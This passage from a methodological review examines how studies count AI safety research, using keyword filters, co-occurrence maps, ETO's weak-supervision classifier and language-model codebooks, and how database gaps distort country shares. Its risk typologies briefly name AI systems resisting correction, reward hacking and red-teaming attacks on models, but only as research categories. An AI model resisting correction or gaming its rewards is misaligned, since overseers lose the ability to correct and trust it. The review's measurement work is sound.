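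Keyword searches can also miss famous papers. Toney and Probasco listed the ten papers that their 18 clusters cited most, along with the trust terms in each title or abstract. None of the ten used "safe" or "safety", so a search of titles and abstracts for "AI safety" would miss them all. The only trust term in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which introduced adversarial examples, was "interpretable".

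Wording also changes over time. The rise in trust terms that Toney and Probasco found in research on adversarial attacks also occurred in two other clusters. The share of papers using these terms rose from 42 to 63 percent in a cluster on explainable AI and from 24 to 45 percent in one on training models without pooling people's data. Conferences may contribute to this. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to choose keywords from an official list, and Probasco and colleagues found that the conference added "safety", "fairness" and "transparency" to the list in 2021. A jump in papers carrying those keywords that year would be weak evidence of a change in what researchers were working on.

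### Testing a keyword filter

Researchers rarely measure both kinds of error, but Roytburg and Miller did for the keyword filter they used to select conference papers. They took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, then tested them on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The safety keywords matched 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 90.7 percent. With so few papers, the true recall could be from about 82 to 95 percent. The test was also easy, because the safety papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. Research that the surveys overlooked may use different words.

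The safety keywords also matched 41.3 percent of the papers that were not about safety (the false-positive rate). The list included "testing" and "validation", which appear in machine-learning abstracts on many subjects. If 50 papers in 1,000 were about safety, a filter with these error rates would find 45 of them and wrongly add 392 others. Its precision would be about 10 percent, and it would select 44 percent of all papers.

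However, when Roytburg and Miller ran both keyword lists on their 102,329 papers, only 11,831 (about 12 percent) matched either list. One possible explanation is that the negative examples in the test were unusually similar to safety papers. It is unclear from the published rates which papers were the negative examples, because 41.3 percent could be 31 of the 75 unrelated papers or 62 of the 150 unrelated and ethics papers combined.

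Neither version fits the results. If the negatives were only the unrelated NeurIPS papers, at least 41 percent of all NeurIPS papers should have matched, but only 13 percent did. If the negatives included the ethics papers, about 52 of the 75 ethics papers must have contained a safety keyword to bring the total to 62. The ethics keywords had a false-positive rate of 56 percent, so by the same reasoning nearly every safety paper must have contained an ethics keyword. But only 9.5 percent of the papers in the final dataset matched both lists.

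The most likely explanation is that the test matched words more loosely than the main search did, perhaps by accepting parts of phrases. Other results also suggest uneven matching. ICLR publishes much the same kind of research as NeurIPS, but only 6 percent of its papers matched. A language model then screened the matches and kept 98 percent of those from ICLR and 53 percent of those from NeurIPS. If the main search was stricter than the test, it wrongly included fewer papers than the 41.3 percent suggests but probably missed more safety papers than the 90.7 percent suggests.

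### From word counts to clusters

Once a search has produced a set of papers, a term co-occurrence map can give an overview of their topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made their map with VOSviewer, a free program that Van Eck and Waltman developed, as did Azmi and colleagues.

The analyst first decides where the terms will come from. *When AI Classifies* (2026), a study of research on AI in public administration, used authors' keywords for one map and phrases of up to three words from titles and abstracts for others. Keywords need careful cleaning. Azmi and colleagues standardised theirs, but their list still has "Reinforcement Learning" in 66 papers and "Reinforcement Learnings" in 38. It also includes "Article", which the database probably added as a label.

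VOSviewer then counts how many papers contain each pair of terms. These counts favour common words, so the program compares each one with the number expected if words were scattered among the papers at random. Suppose that a set of 1,000 abstracts has "reward" in 100, "policy" in 80 and "performance" in 500:

| Pair | Abstracts with both | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward, policy | 40 | 100 × 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8 | 5 |
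| reward, performance | 50 | 100 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50 | 1 |

"Reward" appears with "performance" more often than with "policy", but it appears with "performance" only as often as chance would predict, and with "policy" five times as often as chance would predict. Other formulas give different weights. *Scientific Map of Artificial Intelligence in Communication (2004-2024)* (2025) used the equivalence index, which squares the number of papers containing both terms, then divides by the product of the two terms' totals. Here it gives 0.20 for "policy" and 0.05 for "performance", a fourfold difference instead of a fivefold one.

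VOSviewer forms clusters using the same kind of score as the citation algorithm described earlier, with these ratios in place of citation links. When the resolution, γ, is 1, putting "reward" and "policy" in the same cluster adds 4 to the score. When γ is 6, it subtracts 1, so the program will separate them unless their links to other terms make up for the loss. Neither Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh nor Azmi and colleagues report the resolution they used, so it is hard to know how firmly their data support the number of clusters they found.

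The minimum number of occurrences also affects the map. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on African languages, includes a co-authorship map made with the same program. The map had 173 authors in 6 clusters with a minimum of five papers per author, and 66 authors in 12 clusters with a minimum of ten, possibly because the higher minimum removed people who had connected the groups. On a term map, a high minimum removes rare topics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required a term to appear in at least ten of their 383 papers, so a subject discussed in nine could not appear under its own name. They also set a relevance cut-off of 60 percent, which in VOSviewer normally means dropping the 40 percent of terms that are least specific to a topic.

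Probasco and colleagues warn against reading too much into the links between terms. Two terms may appear together because both are common, because authors confuse them, or because authors use one of them in several senses. Comparing the counts with those expected by chance solves only the first problem.

### What the searches found

Juric and colleagues found that interpretability, including explainable AI, contributed more than any other topic to the growth of safety research up to 2019. AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system) had few papers throughout.

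The growth of each topic is more informative than its size, because some queries were much broader than others. "Explainable" combined with "machine learning" matches a large applied literature, while "reward hacking" is a specialist phrase. The papers' own keywords suggest that much of the collection came from that applied literature. "Decision trees" appeared 1,017 times, "fuzzy systems" 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times, and all three are general techniques that long predate current concerns about AI safety. Juric and colleagues called value alignment the most important topic in the long term, but they based this on an argument about systems more capable than people, not on the counts.

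Azmi and colleagues counted papers that use the label "AI safety" or "safe AI". The number rose from 38 in 2020 to 198 in 2024, and 82 percent of the 608 papers appeared in 2021 or later. Their keyword map has one group of terms on ethics and governance, another on cybersecurity, adversarial attacks and robustness, and a third on existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment.

Authors in the United States contributed to 37 percent of the papers and authors in China to 8 percent. In the cluster on adversarial neural networks that Rahkovsky and colleagues examined, China's share was 24 percent. The two sets cover different years, but the gap suggests that many Chinese researchers do work that others call safety but don't use the label themselves. A single author's choice of words can also affect the results. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for the most papers, with 25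 each, and Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, has 25 papers in the set.

Even this narrow query returned some stray papers. The 20 most cited include a review of battery management for aircraft and a paper whose framework happens to have the acronym SAFE-AI. The second paper is about explaining AI systems, so it may belong in the results anyway.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map has four clusters. The largest contains terms about people, health, society and trust. The others cover safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples) with noisy data, and adversarial attacks. They also sorted the papers by hand into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

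1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes interpretability
3. misspecified systems, built to the wrong requirements
4. lack of control, including goals that don't match human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, when a system causes harm while learning by trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. data that changes over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

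Interpretability belongs to the second most common type of risk but has no cluster of its own on the map. Its vocabulary may be spread among the other clusters, so a topic without its own cluster is not necessarily small. Adversarial attacks rank only sixth, although they dominated the robustness research in Toner and Acharya's count. This is probably because Toner and Acharya used "adversarial example" as a search term, while "robust*" also brings in a large literature on noisy data.

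### Safety as ordinary engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from their results that AI safety continues the safety work done on other technologies. They match each of their four clusters to older fields. Concern for people and society resembles the aims of aviation and medical safety, and safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within set limits. Work on noisy data corresponds to reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks to cybersecurity. If they are right, people who doubt that AI threatens human survival still have good reason to work on AI safety.

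Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a practical way to reduce a risk. She recommends borrowing practices from older fields, such as aviation's confidential database of near misses. One objection is that today's fixes may not work on a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that aircraft inspection improved through decades of learning from failures. This reply is persuasive for failures that people can survive and study, but critics worried about extinction doubt that the first serious failure would be one of them.

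The review has strengths as evidence about the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the papers in full and excluded those that did not state a need for safe AI, so ordinary engineering papers could not qualify just by containing the word "robust". They also followed citations from 11 influential safety papers, which let them include more speculative work.

But two of the search's three safety terms, "safe*" and "robust*", are standard engineering vocabulary, so any collection built with them is likely to resemble engineering. Azmi and colleagues searched for the label instead, and existential risk was prominent on their map. Similar subject matter also doesn't show that one field grew out of another. Counting how often the collected papers cite research on aviation safety or control theory would be a better test.

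The review also relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that much safety research first appears as preprints or on online forums. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares safety and ethics research, applied the same criteria and added 1,397 papers to the original 383, drawn from 35 labs and other sources, including individual researchers. The new papers outnumber the old by more than three to one. Some appeared after the first search, so the ratio doesn't measure that search's recall, but it suggests that a database search can miss much of what safety organisations produce. Even the larger collection leaves out blog posts, because they usually lack the metadata this kind of analysis needs.

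## Finding safety research with a trained classifier

A classifier labels each article separately, so it can find a single safety paper in a robotics cluster or one that uses none of the expected keywords. CSET uses classifiers because keyword queries go out of date and citation clusters don't match topics neatly (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*). However, someone has to define the category and label enough examples to train and test a model. ETO did this for AI safety in 2023. Its results appear in the Research Almanac, a public dashboard, and are the source of the often repeated estimate that safety makes up 2 percent of AI research.

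### What ETO counts as safety

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, "with minimal adverse side effects", in real-world conditions. Good results in the lab may not carry over to real use, where the data can differ from the training data and people may attack the system. If a system's makers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes they did not intend anything illegal or widely condemned.

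| Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise and unfamiliar data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Reward specification and alignment with human values | Philosophical arguments about what is fair or ethical |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Use of AI against problems in other areas, such as crime |
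| Monitoring, control, testing and verification | Indirect effects, such as AI destabilising governments |
| Governance, training and interface design that affect how systems perform | Research agendas and studies of AI research |

Safety must also be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. If the main subject is unclear, the article doesn't count. Some articles are still hard to classify under these rules, notably in public policy.

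This definition is much wider than the three areas Toner and Acharya searched for. It adds bias, testing, user training and systems that work well alongside people. It applies regardless of the size of the possible harm, so a paper on unfair credit scores and a paper on losing control of an advanced system can both qualify.

### From hand labels to a classifier

To apply the definition, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. According to ETO, the articles came from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories with a known link to safety. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written rules, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time. If both groups had marked a third of the articles as safety research, they would agree 56 percent of the time by chance,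 and kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be 0.44.

A few thousand examples is a small training set for such a varied subject, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and used weak supervision, a technique that replaces most hand labelling with many rough rules. Each rule, called a labelling function, votes for or against a label or abstains. One function might vote for safety if an abstract contains "adversarial example", and another might vote against it if a title contains "helmet detection". Any single rule will often be wrong, but combining their votes can be more reliable.

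ETO put 15 percent of the articles in a development set, 15 percent in a validation set and 70 percent in a training set. It then took these steps:

1. Staff used the development set to write and test labelling functions, and kept those with a precision of at least 74 percent. Some were suggestions from Snorkel Flow, the software platform they used.
2. The platform combined the functions' votes into one provisional, or "weak", label for each training article.
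3. ETO trained a logistic regression model to predict the weak labels.
4. It compared the model's output with the staff's own labels on the validation set.
5. It ran the model on all English-language AI articles in its database.

Of the 83 labelling functions, 69 checked for words, text patterns, venues or publication dates, and the other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded articles a paper fell into. In the development set, 99 percent of articles received at least one vote, and the average article received 5.3. The functions disagreed on 10.5 percent of articles. This low rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because rules that look for related words tend to make the same mistakes.

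Logistic regression gives each feature of an article a weight, adds the weights up to get a score, s, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). A score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 2 means 88 percent. The model is useful as a last step because it can learn which other features tend to accompany the ones in the rules, and so flag an article that no rule matches. But it also learns the rules' errors, and it still has some of the weaknesses of keywords because most of the rules match text.

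Using publication dates is a particular problem for measuring growth. If a function votes against older articles because safety research used to be rare, the model may learn to reject articles that use the vocabulary of that period. Some of the growth it later finds would then come from the rule. ETO does not say how much weight the date rules had.

### How well the classifier did

On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 percent, a recall of 79.8 percent and an F1 of 76.3 percent for safety articles. ETO also gives a "macro-averaged" F1 of 82.5 percent, which is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all others. The F1 for the others must therefore be 88.7 percent. Only one mix of articles fits all these figures, and it looks like this for every 1,000 articles:

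| | Staff: safety | Staff: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safety | 247 | 91 | 338 |
| Classifier: other | 62 | 600 | 662 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

About 31 percent of the validation articles were about safety. The classifier wrongly flagged 91 of the other 691, a false-positive rate of 13 percent.

The classifier also matched the staff's labels on 847 articles in 1,000, or 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for other CSET researchers. This doesn't show that the classifier judges safety research better than those researchers do, because the articles they checked may have been harder, or the classifier may have learned labeling habits specific to the ETO staff. Since human agreement is this low, a second reader would probably have agreed with the classifier on some of its "errors".

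The validation set may also have been small. If ETO split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, it had about 420 for validation. The margin of error would then be around 7 percentage points for both precision and recall.

### Correcting the 2 percent

A classifier inflates the safety share by a factor of recall divided by precision, so undoing that factor gives an estimate of the true share:

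true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

If the classifier flags 2 percent of AI articles, the true share is 2 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 = 1.8 percent. The correction is small because the classifier's precision and recall are similar.

But precision tends to fall when the target is rarer. Safety articles made up 31 percent of the validation set but perhaps 2 percent of all AI articles. If 13 percent of the other articles had been wrongly flagged as safety research, ETO would have flagged around 14 percent of all AI articles.

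The classifier flagged only about 2 percent of articles, so its false-positive rate must be far lower on ordinary AI articles than it was in validation. This makes sense because many of the validation articles came from places chosen for their link to safety, and a workshop paper that narrowly fails the definition is harder to reject than a paper on faster image compression. It is unclear whether the rate fell far enough to keep precision at 73 percent. That would require a rate of about 0.5 percent, 24 times lower than in validation. If the rate were 1.2 percent, 11 times lower, precision would be only 40 percent and the true share of safety articles would be 1.0 percent.

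The 40 percent figure is an illustrative assumption. Recall could also differ, for example because many database records have no abstract, which leaves the classifier with only a title. The table shows what happens if either or both are worse than in validation.

| Precision | Recall | True share if 2% flagged | True share if 3% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% (validation) | 79.8% (validation) | 1.8% | 2.7% |
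| 40% (assumed) | 79.8% (validation) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 73.1% (validation) | 50% (assumed) | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 40% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The formula treats the total number of AI articles as correct, although that number comes from another classifier that also makes errors. An article that the AI classifier misses can't be counted as safety research, which probably matters most for work that borders on law or social science.

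Anyone could measure the classifier's precision fairly easily, because ETO publishes its labels for the works in OpenAlex, a free database of research. Reading a random 200 of the flagged works would measure precision to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring recall would take much more work, because a reader might find only four missed safety papers in every 1,000 unflagged AI articles. CSET labeled random samples for two of its later classifiers, on large language models and chip design, and Aiken and colleagues report precision of 88 and 86 percent. But those classifiers work by prompting a language model, so their scores can't replace a test of the safety classifier.

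The safety classifier is also ageing. ETO's change log lists no retraining since 2023, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew 886 percent between 2019 and 2024, with more than 130,000 articles published over the whole period. Much of the newest safety research therefore concerns systems that were uncommon in the literature when ETO's staff labelled their examples, and it may use words the classifier never learned to associate with safety.

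### Three counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has released three sets of results, each covering six years. The Almanac gives no overall total for the latest period, but it lists 11,829 American safety articles as 21 percent of the world's and 6,772 Chinese ones as 12 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's figures for AI as a whole similarly imply about 1.84 million articles, so about 3 percent of AI articles were flagged as safety research.

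| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| Share of AI research | about 2% | about 2% | about 3% |
| With US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US share of the most cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |

The rise from 2 to 3 percent is less sudden than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and 30,000 safety articles is 2.5 percent of that, though both counts are rounded.

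The safety share also rose quickly over the six years, which an average doesn't show. Annual output of safety articles grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, to 4.15 times its starting level, while AI research as a whole grew 121 percent, to 2.21 times, so the safety share in 2022 was almost 1.9 times the share in 2017. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found similar growth, 312 percent, between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023.

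Safety articles in the 2018–2023 data also averaged more citations than AI articles overall, 28 compared with 16. False positives make this comparison hard to interpret, because the safety average includes citations to articles that were wrongly flagged as safety research.

### Why the American share halved

The reported American share fell from 40 to 21 percent while ETO's six-year window moved forward by only two years. Consecutive windows share five of their six years, so a real change between them would have to come almost entirely from the newly added year.

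That can't explain the first fall. If output grew steadily, about 2,200 of the first 30,000 articles were from 2017. Without them, 27,800 remain, of which 40 percent, or about 11,100, would have an American author. In the second count, 30 percent of 45,000 is 13,500. So only 2,400 of the 17,200 additional articles, or 14 percent, could have had an American author. The American share is very unlikely to have dropped from 40 to 14 percent in a single year, so the records for earlier years must have changed as well.

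The second fall is even clearer, because the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829. ETO had moved the window by dropping 2018 and adding 2024, and by its own figures American output rose 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. If the records had stayed the same, the count would almost certainly have risen.

ETO overhauled its affiliation data between these two counts. It uses an author's affiliation, the organisation they give on a paper, to assign the paper to a country. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says that a new method for identifying organisations added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries. It also corrected errors, which lowered some publication counts. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of the database of that name, shows how such errors arise. In one record, an algorithm had combined the author's real affiliation with organisations from the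 funding section and others with no apparent connection to the paper, including a South Korean drug company. Mistakes like this could inflate the count of any country with many large research funders, and removing them would lower it.

ETO also removed the commercial database Web of Science in the same overhaul, and lost about 7 percent of its publications as a result. It found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the loss is unlikely to have affected the American share much.

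The ranking of organisations changed too. In the 2018–2023 results, Google came first and Tsinghua University was the only institution outside the United States in the top ten. In the 2019–2024 results, Carnegie Mellon came first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The two periods share five years, so a real change of that size is unlikely. ETO's method also treats a company and its research division as separate organisations if authors name them differently, so a company's rank can depend on which name its staff list as their affiliation.

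The overhaul came too late to explain the fall from 40 to 30 percent, which ETO has not accounted for. ETO also says that, among the most cited articles, American authors lost "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans since the previous analysis, but the published American share fell by 14 points and the European share rose by 2. Perhaps ETO was comparing the new results with a revised version of the old ones.

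### Articles without a country

Missing affiliations lower every country's share because ETO divides a country's articles by all safety articles, including those with no known country. If half of all articles had no country on record, a country that produced 40 percent of the research would appear to produce 20 percent.

The Almanac doesn't state how many safety articles lack a country, but the number is probably large. The top ten countries' shares total only 57 percent, even though a paper with authors in two countries counts toward both. Japan is tenth, with 931 articles, so at least 26 more countries would each have to publish almost as much as Japan to account for the remaining 24,000 or so. The next table shows the American share of articles with a known country under different assumptions about how many have one.

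| Articles with a known country (assumed) | US share of those articles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 65% | 32% |
| 50% | 42% |

Gaps of this size are common in the databases that ETO draws on. *OpenAlex* cites a finding that over 60 percent of that database's records lack some or all institutional information. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found no country for 60 to 64 percent of works from each year between 2000 and 2005. Those figures cover all subjects and kinds of publication, and the second is for older work, so they probably overstate the gaps in recent AI articles. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Najko Jahn, an analyst at Göttingen's university library, cites studies that found OpenAlex's country data as complete as that of commercial databases.

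The gaps also change over time. In *Decrease in affiliation metadata* (2025), Jahn reported that only about 6 percent of articles published by Elsevier in 2025 had affiliations in a new version of OpenAlex, and that the decline affected articles from 2024 onwards. OpenAlex then announced in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had restored links to institutions for about 20 million works. Both the loss and the restoration can shift country shares without any change in who is doing the research.

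Missing affiliations spread evenly across countries can't explain the whole pattern, however. A loss big enough to cut the American share from 40 to 30 percent would also have cut China's from 12 to 9 and Europe's from 19 to 14. But China's share stayed at 12 percent and Europe's fell only to 18. Either American articles lost more affiliations than others, or real growth elsewhere made up for the loss.

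AI research as a whole is a rough control because the same database changes affected it. The American share of all AI articles fell from 18 percent for 2017–2022 to 14 percent for 2019–2024, a drop of about a fifth. The same proportional drop would have lowered the American share of safety research from 40 to 31 percent. The remaining 10 points of the decline are specific to safety. They could reflect faster growth in other countries, or the gaps and corrections may have had more effect on the kinds of publication American safety researchers use.

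There is good evidence that other countries were catching up. Between 2019 and 2024, safety output grew 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India, but only 66 percent in the United States, the slowest growth of the ten leading countries. In the first count there were 3.3 American safety articles for each Chinese one, and in the latest there are 1.7. If both countries grew steadily at these rates, moving the window two years later would reduce the ratio from 3.3 to about 2.2. Real growth could therefore account for well over half of the fall in the ratio, if the growth figures are sound.

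A better comparison is the share of each country's AI articles that are about safety. Articles with no affiliation are left out of both counts, so missing affiliations matter less. ETO gave its first results to the news site Semafor, which reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones for 2017–2021. The current figures, for 2019–2024, are 4.5 percent and 1.5 percent. The American share has hardly changed and is now about three times the Chinese share.

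### Chinese-language work and recent years

The figures for China cover only research with an English title or abstract, because ETO doesn't run the classifier on anything else. ETO's database also lacks many journals based in China, including some that earlier versions covered before ETO and other foreign organisations lost access to them. Chinese journal articles that are in a database may still not be linked to China, because some have no affiliation text. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that only 68 percent of those in OpenAlex had any.

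China's 6,772 safety articles are therefore probably an undercount. The effect on its 1.5 percent safety share is harder to predict, because the missing journals would also add to China's AI total. Including them could lower the share if they mostly publish applied work. The gap in volume between the United States and China would narrow in either case.

Data for recent years are incomplete for every country. ETO warns that the latest two years may have substantial gaps because its sources take time to add new publications. These gaps especially affect growth rates, which compare only the first and last years of a window. If a fifth of the final year's articles were missing, true growth of 400 percent would appear as 300 percent. The gaps affect the safety share less, as long as safety articles and other AI articles are added at the same pace. If safety research appears first as preprints,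 which databases can add within days, more often than other AI research does, the share for the newest year will start too high and fall as journal articles are added.

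## Finding safety research with language models

ETO needed thousands of hand-labelled articles and dozens of labelling functions to build its classifier. A language model can do the same job from written instructions. The researcher writes a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for borderline papers, then puts it into a prompt with a paper's title and abstract. The model returns a category, often with a sentence of justification. This needs no training set, and the researcher can change the definition of safety by editing the prompt and running it again.

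Two studies from 2026 used this method to count safety papers at major AI conferences: the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset and website, and *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro. The two studies found almost the same share of safety papers in every year they both cover. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they used similar codebooks and models from the same company on many of the same papers.

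### Writing the instructions

A language model can use context that a keyword search ignores. Silva and Oduro chose one partly because words such as "alignment" have several meanings. Roytburg and Miller used a language model only on papers that had already matched a keyword, so it could remove false matches but not recover papers the keywords had missed.

The categories in the prompt strongly affect the result. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025), a study of exaggerated claims in machine-learning papers, used a model to assign exactly one of 62 subfields to each paper from earlier years that had no subfield label. One subfield combined safety with fairness and other "societal considerations", and another was reinforcement learning. A paper on safe reinforcement learning fits both but can have only one label, so counting the papers in the first subfield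 would be a poor way to measure how much safety research there is.

Codebooks therefore often include tie-break rules. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, used a prompt with a rule to prefer "Computer Vision" for papers that apply deep learning to images. Silva and Oduro instructed their model to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases. ETO instead left out any article whose main subject was unclear.

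People can also correct a model's labels. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had GPT-4o suggest a category for each paper, then reviewed the suggestions and changed some. They acknowledge that papers touching several research areas may have no clear best category. Reviewing every label is feasible for papers from one group of companies but would be slow for tens of thousands of conference papers.

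### Two counts of conference papers

The Tracker covers every main-conference paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted these 55,794 papers into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety. Each safety paper also received one of 17 subdomains and a score on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety.

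Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, after excluding 54 that had no usable abstract. The conferences were the Tracker's three, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash classified them in two stages:

1. A short prompt sorted every paper into one of four classes. This screen kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.
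2. A prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of borderline cases, rated how central that concern was to each paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for one of several equal goals and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro removed papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers, or 3.1 percent of the total. The same prompt recorded each paper's subdomain, methods and evidence.

Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the screen cut the cost by about 81 percent. The screen is lenient because the second stage can remove a paper that doesn't belong but can't bring back one that the screen dropped. The second stage also can't move a paper from ethics to safety, although its output can flag a disagreement with the original class.

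Even a lenient screen can miss many relevant papers when the target is rare. This one dropped 60,916 papers. If 1 percent of those were about safety, there would be another 609 safety papers, and the safety share would rise from 3.1 to 4.0 percent.

### The motivation gate

Silva and Oduro call the 1-to-3 rating a "motivation gate" and say it is their least reliable label. To test it, they ran the same prompts on a sample of papers with Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 85 percent of the ratings, but kappa was only 0.46. For the screen, they agreed on 98 percent of papers and kappa was 0.89.

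The gate's figures also imply that nearly all the disagreements were papers that DeepSeek rated as side notes and Gemma would have kept. Together, the figures give a chance agreement of about 0.72. DeepSeek passed 77 percent of the papers, so Gemma must have passed about 91 percent, since 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.72.

One of the paper's two authors judged the 34 disagreements and sided with DeepSeek on 29. This supports the stricter gate, but the author had helped write the codebook, and the paper doesn't say clearly whether the author could see the models' answers. The same author sided with DeepSeek on only 12 of 30 disagreements about the screen. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one on "bias" in the statistical sense. Errors of this kind are to be expected from a lenient screen.

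The gate matters most for estimates of growth. Without it, safety's share would be roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Silva and Oduro argue that this steady gap shows the growth is not an artefact of the screen, but adding 2 points changes a small share proportionally more than a large one. The share would be 2 percent or a little more in 2020 instead of 0.5, and about 8 percent in 2025 instead of 6.4. Growth over the period would then be at most about fourfold, compared with thirteenfold after the gate. Perhaps most of the early papers did treat safety as a side note, or their abstracts may have described the same concerns in words that the model rates as less central.

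### Nearly the same share every year

| Year | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% (9 of 2,701) | not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% (26 of 3,669) | 0.5% (34 of 6,946) |
| 2021–22 | 0.8% (79 of 9,672) | 0.7% (126 of 16,935) |
| 2023 | 1.5% (101 of 6,619) | 1.5% (160 of 10,736) |
| 2024 | 4.2% (370 of 8,905) | 4.0% (580 of 14,513) |
| 2025 | 6.1% (744 of 12,249) | 6.4% (1,282 of 20,160) |
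| 2026 | 8.3% (999 of 11,979) | not covered |

Silva and Oduro's figure for 2021–22 is their total minus the figures for the other years. The two studies never differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points, and in both, the number of safety papers rose about 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024.

The Tracker's safety share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure depends on nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed another nine that year, the growth would be 12.5-fold. The doubling from 4.2 to 8.3 percent between 2024 and 2026 is much more reliable because it is based on hundreds of papers in each year. The 2026 data doesn't include NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar safety shares, so adding it would probably not change the result much.

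The studies' results match partly because they use many of the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 40,885, or 59 percent, of the papers in Silva and Oduro's study. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, the two studies have the same number of papers from these conferences.

The agreement also depends on the motivation gate, which uses the label Silva and Oduro trust least. The Tracker rates how central safety is to each paper but counts every paper in its safety class, whatever the rating. Its safety share for 2020 to 2025 was 3.2 percent, while Silva and Oduro's was 3.1 percent after the gate and 4.6 percent before it.

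Two studies can also report the same share while counting different papers, so the best test would be to compare their lists paper by paper. The Tracker's list is public, and Silva and Oduro have said they will release theirs when their paper is accepted.

### What the papers are about

| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
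| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| All others | 267 (11%) | 237 (11%) |

Alignment training means training a model to behave as people want, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Safeguards are defences such as filters that block dangerous requests. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

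Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both studies. The studies differ most on adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which overlap because both involve attacks on models. Together, these two subdomains make up 25 percent of safety papers in each study, so the language models that classified the papers seem to have found about the same amount of this work but divided it differently. However, the periods covered don't match exactly, and 43 percent of the Tracker's safety papers are from 2026.

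The studies' results agree less for the early years. In the Tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were about interpreting or monitoring models, while the groups that cover robustness, alignment training and threats had only six between them. One likely reason is that Silva and Oduro's rules put the robustness of image classifiers under reliability. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the two studies reached similar shares for the early years by counting different papers.

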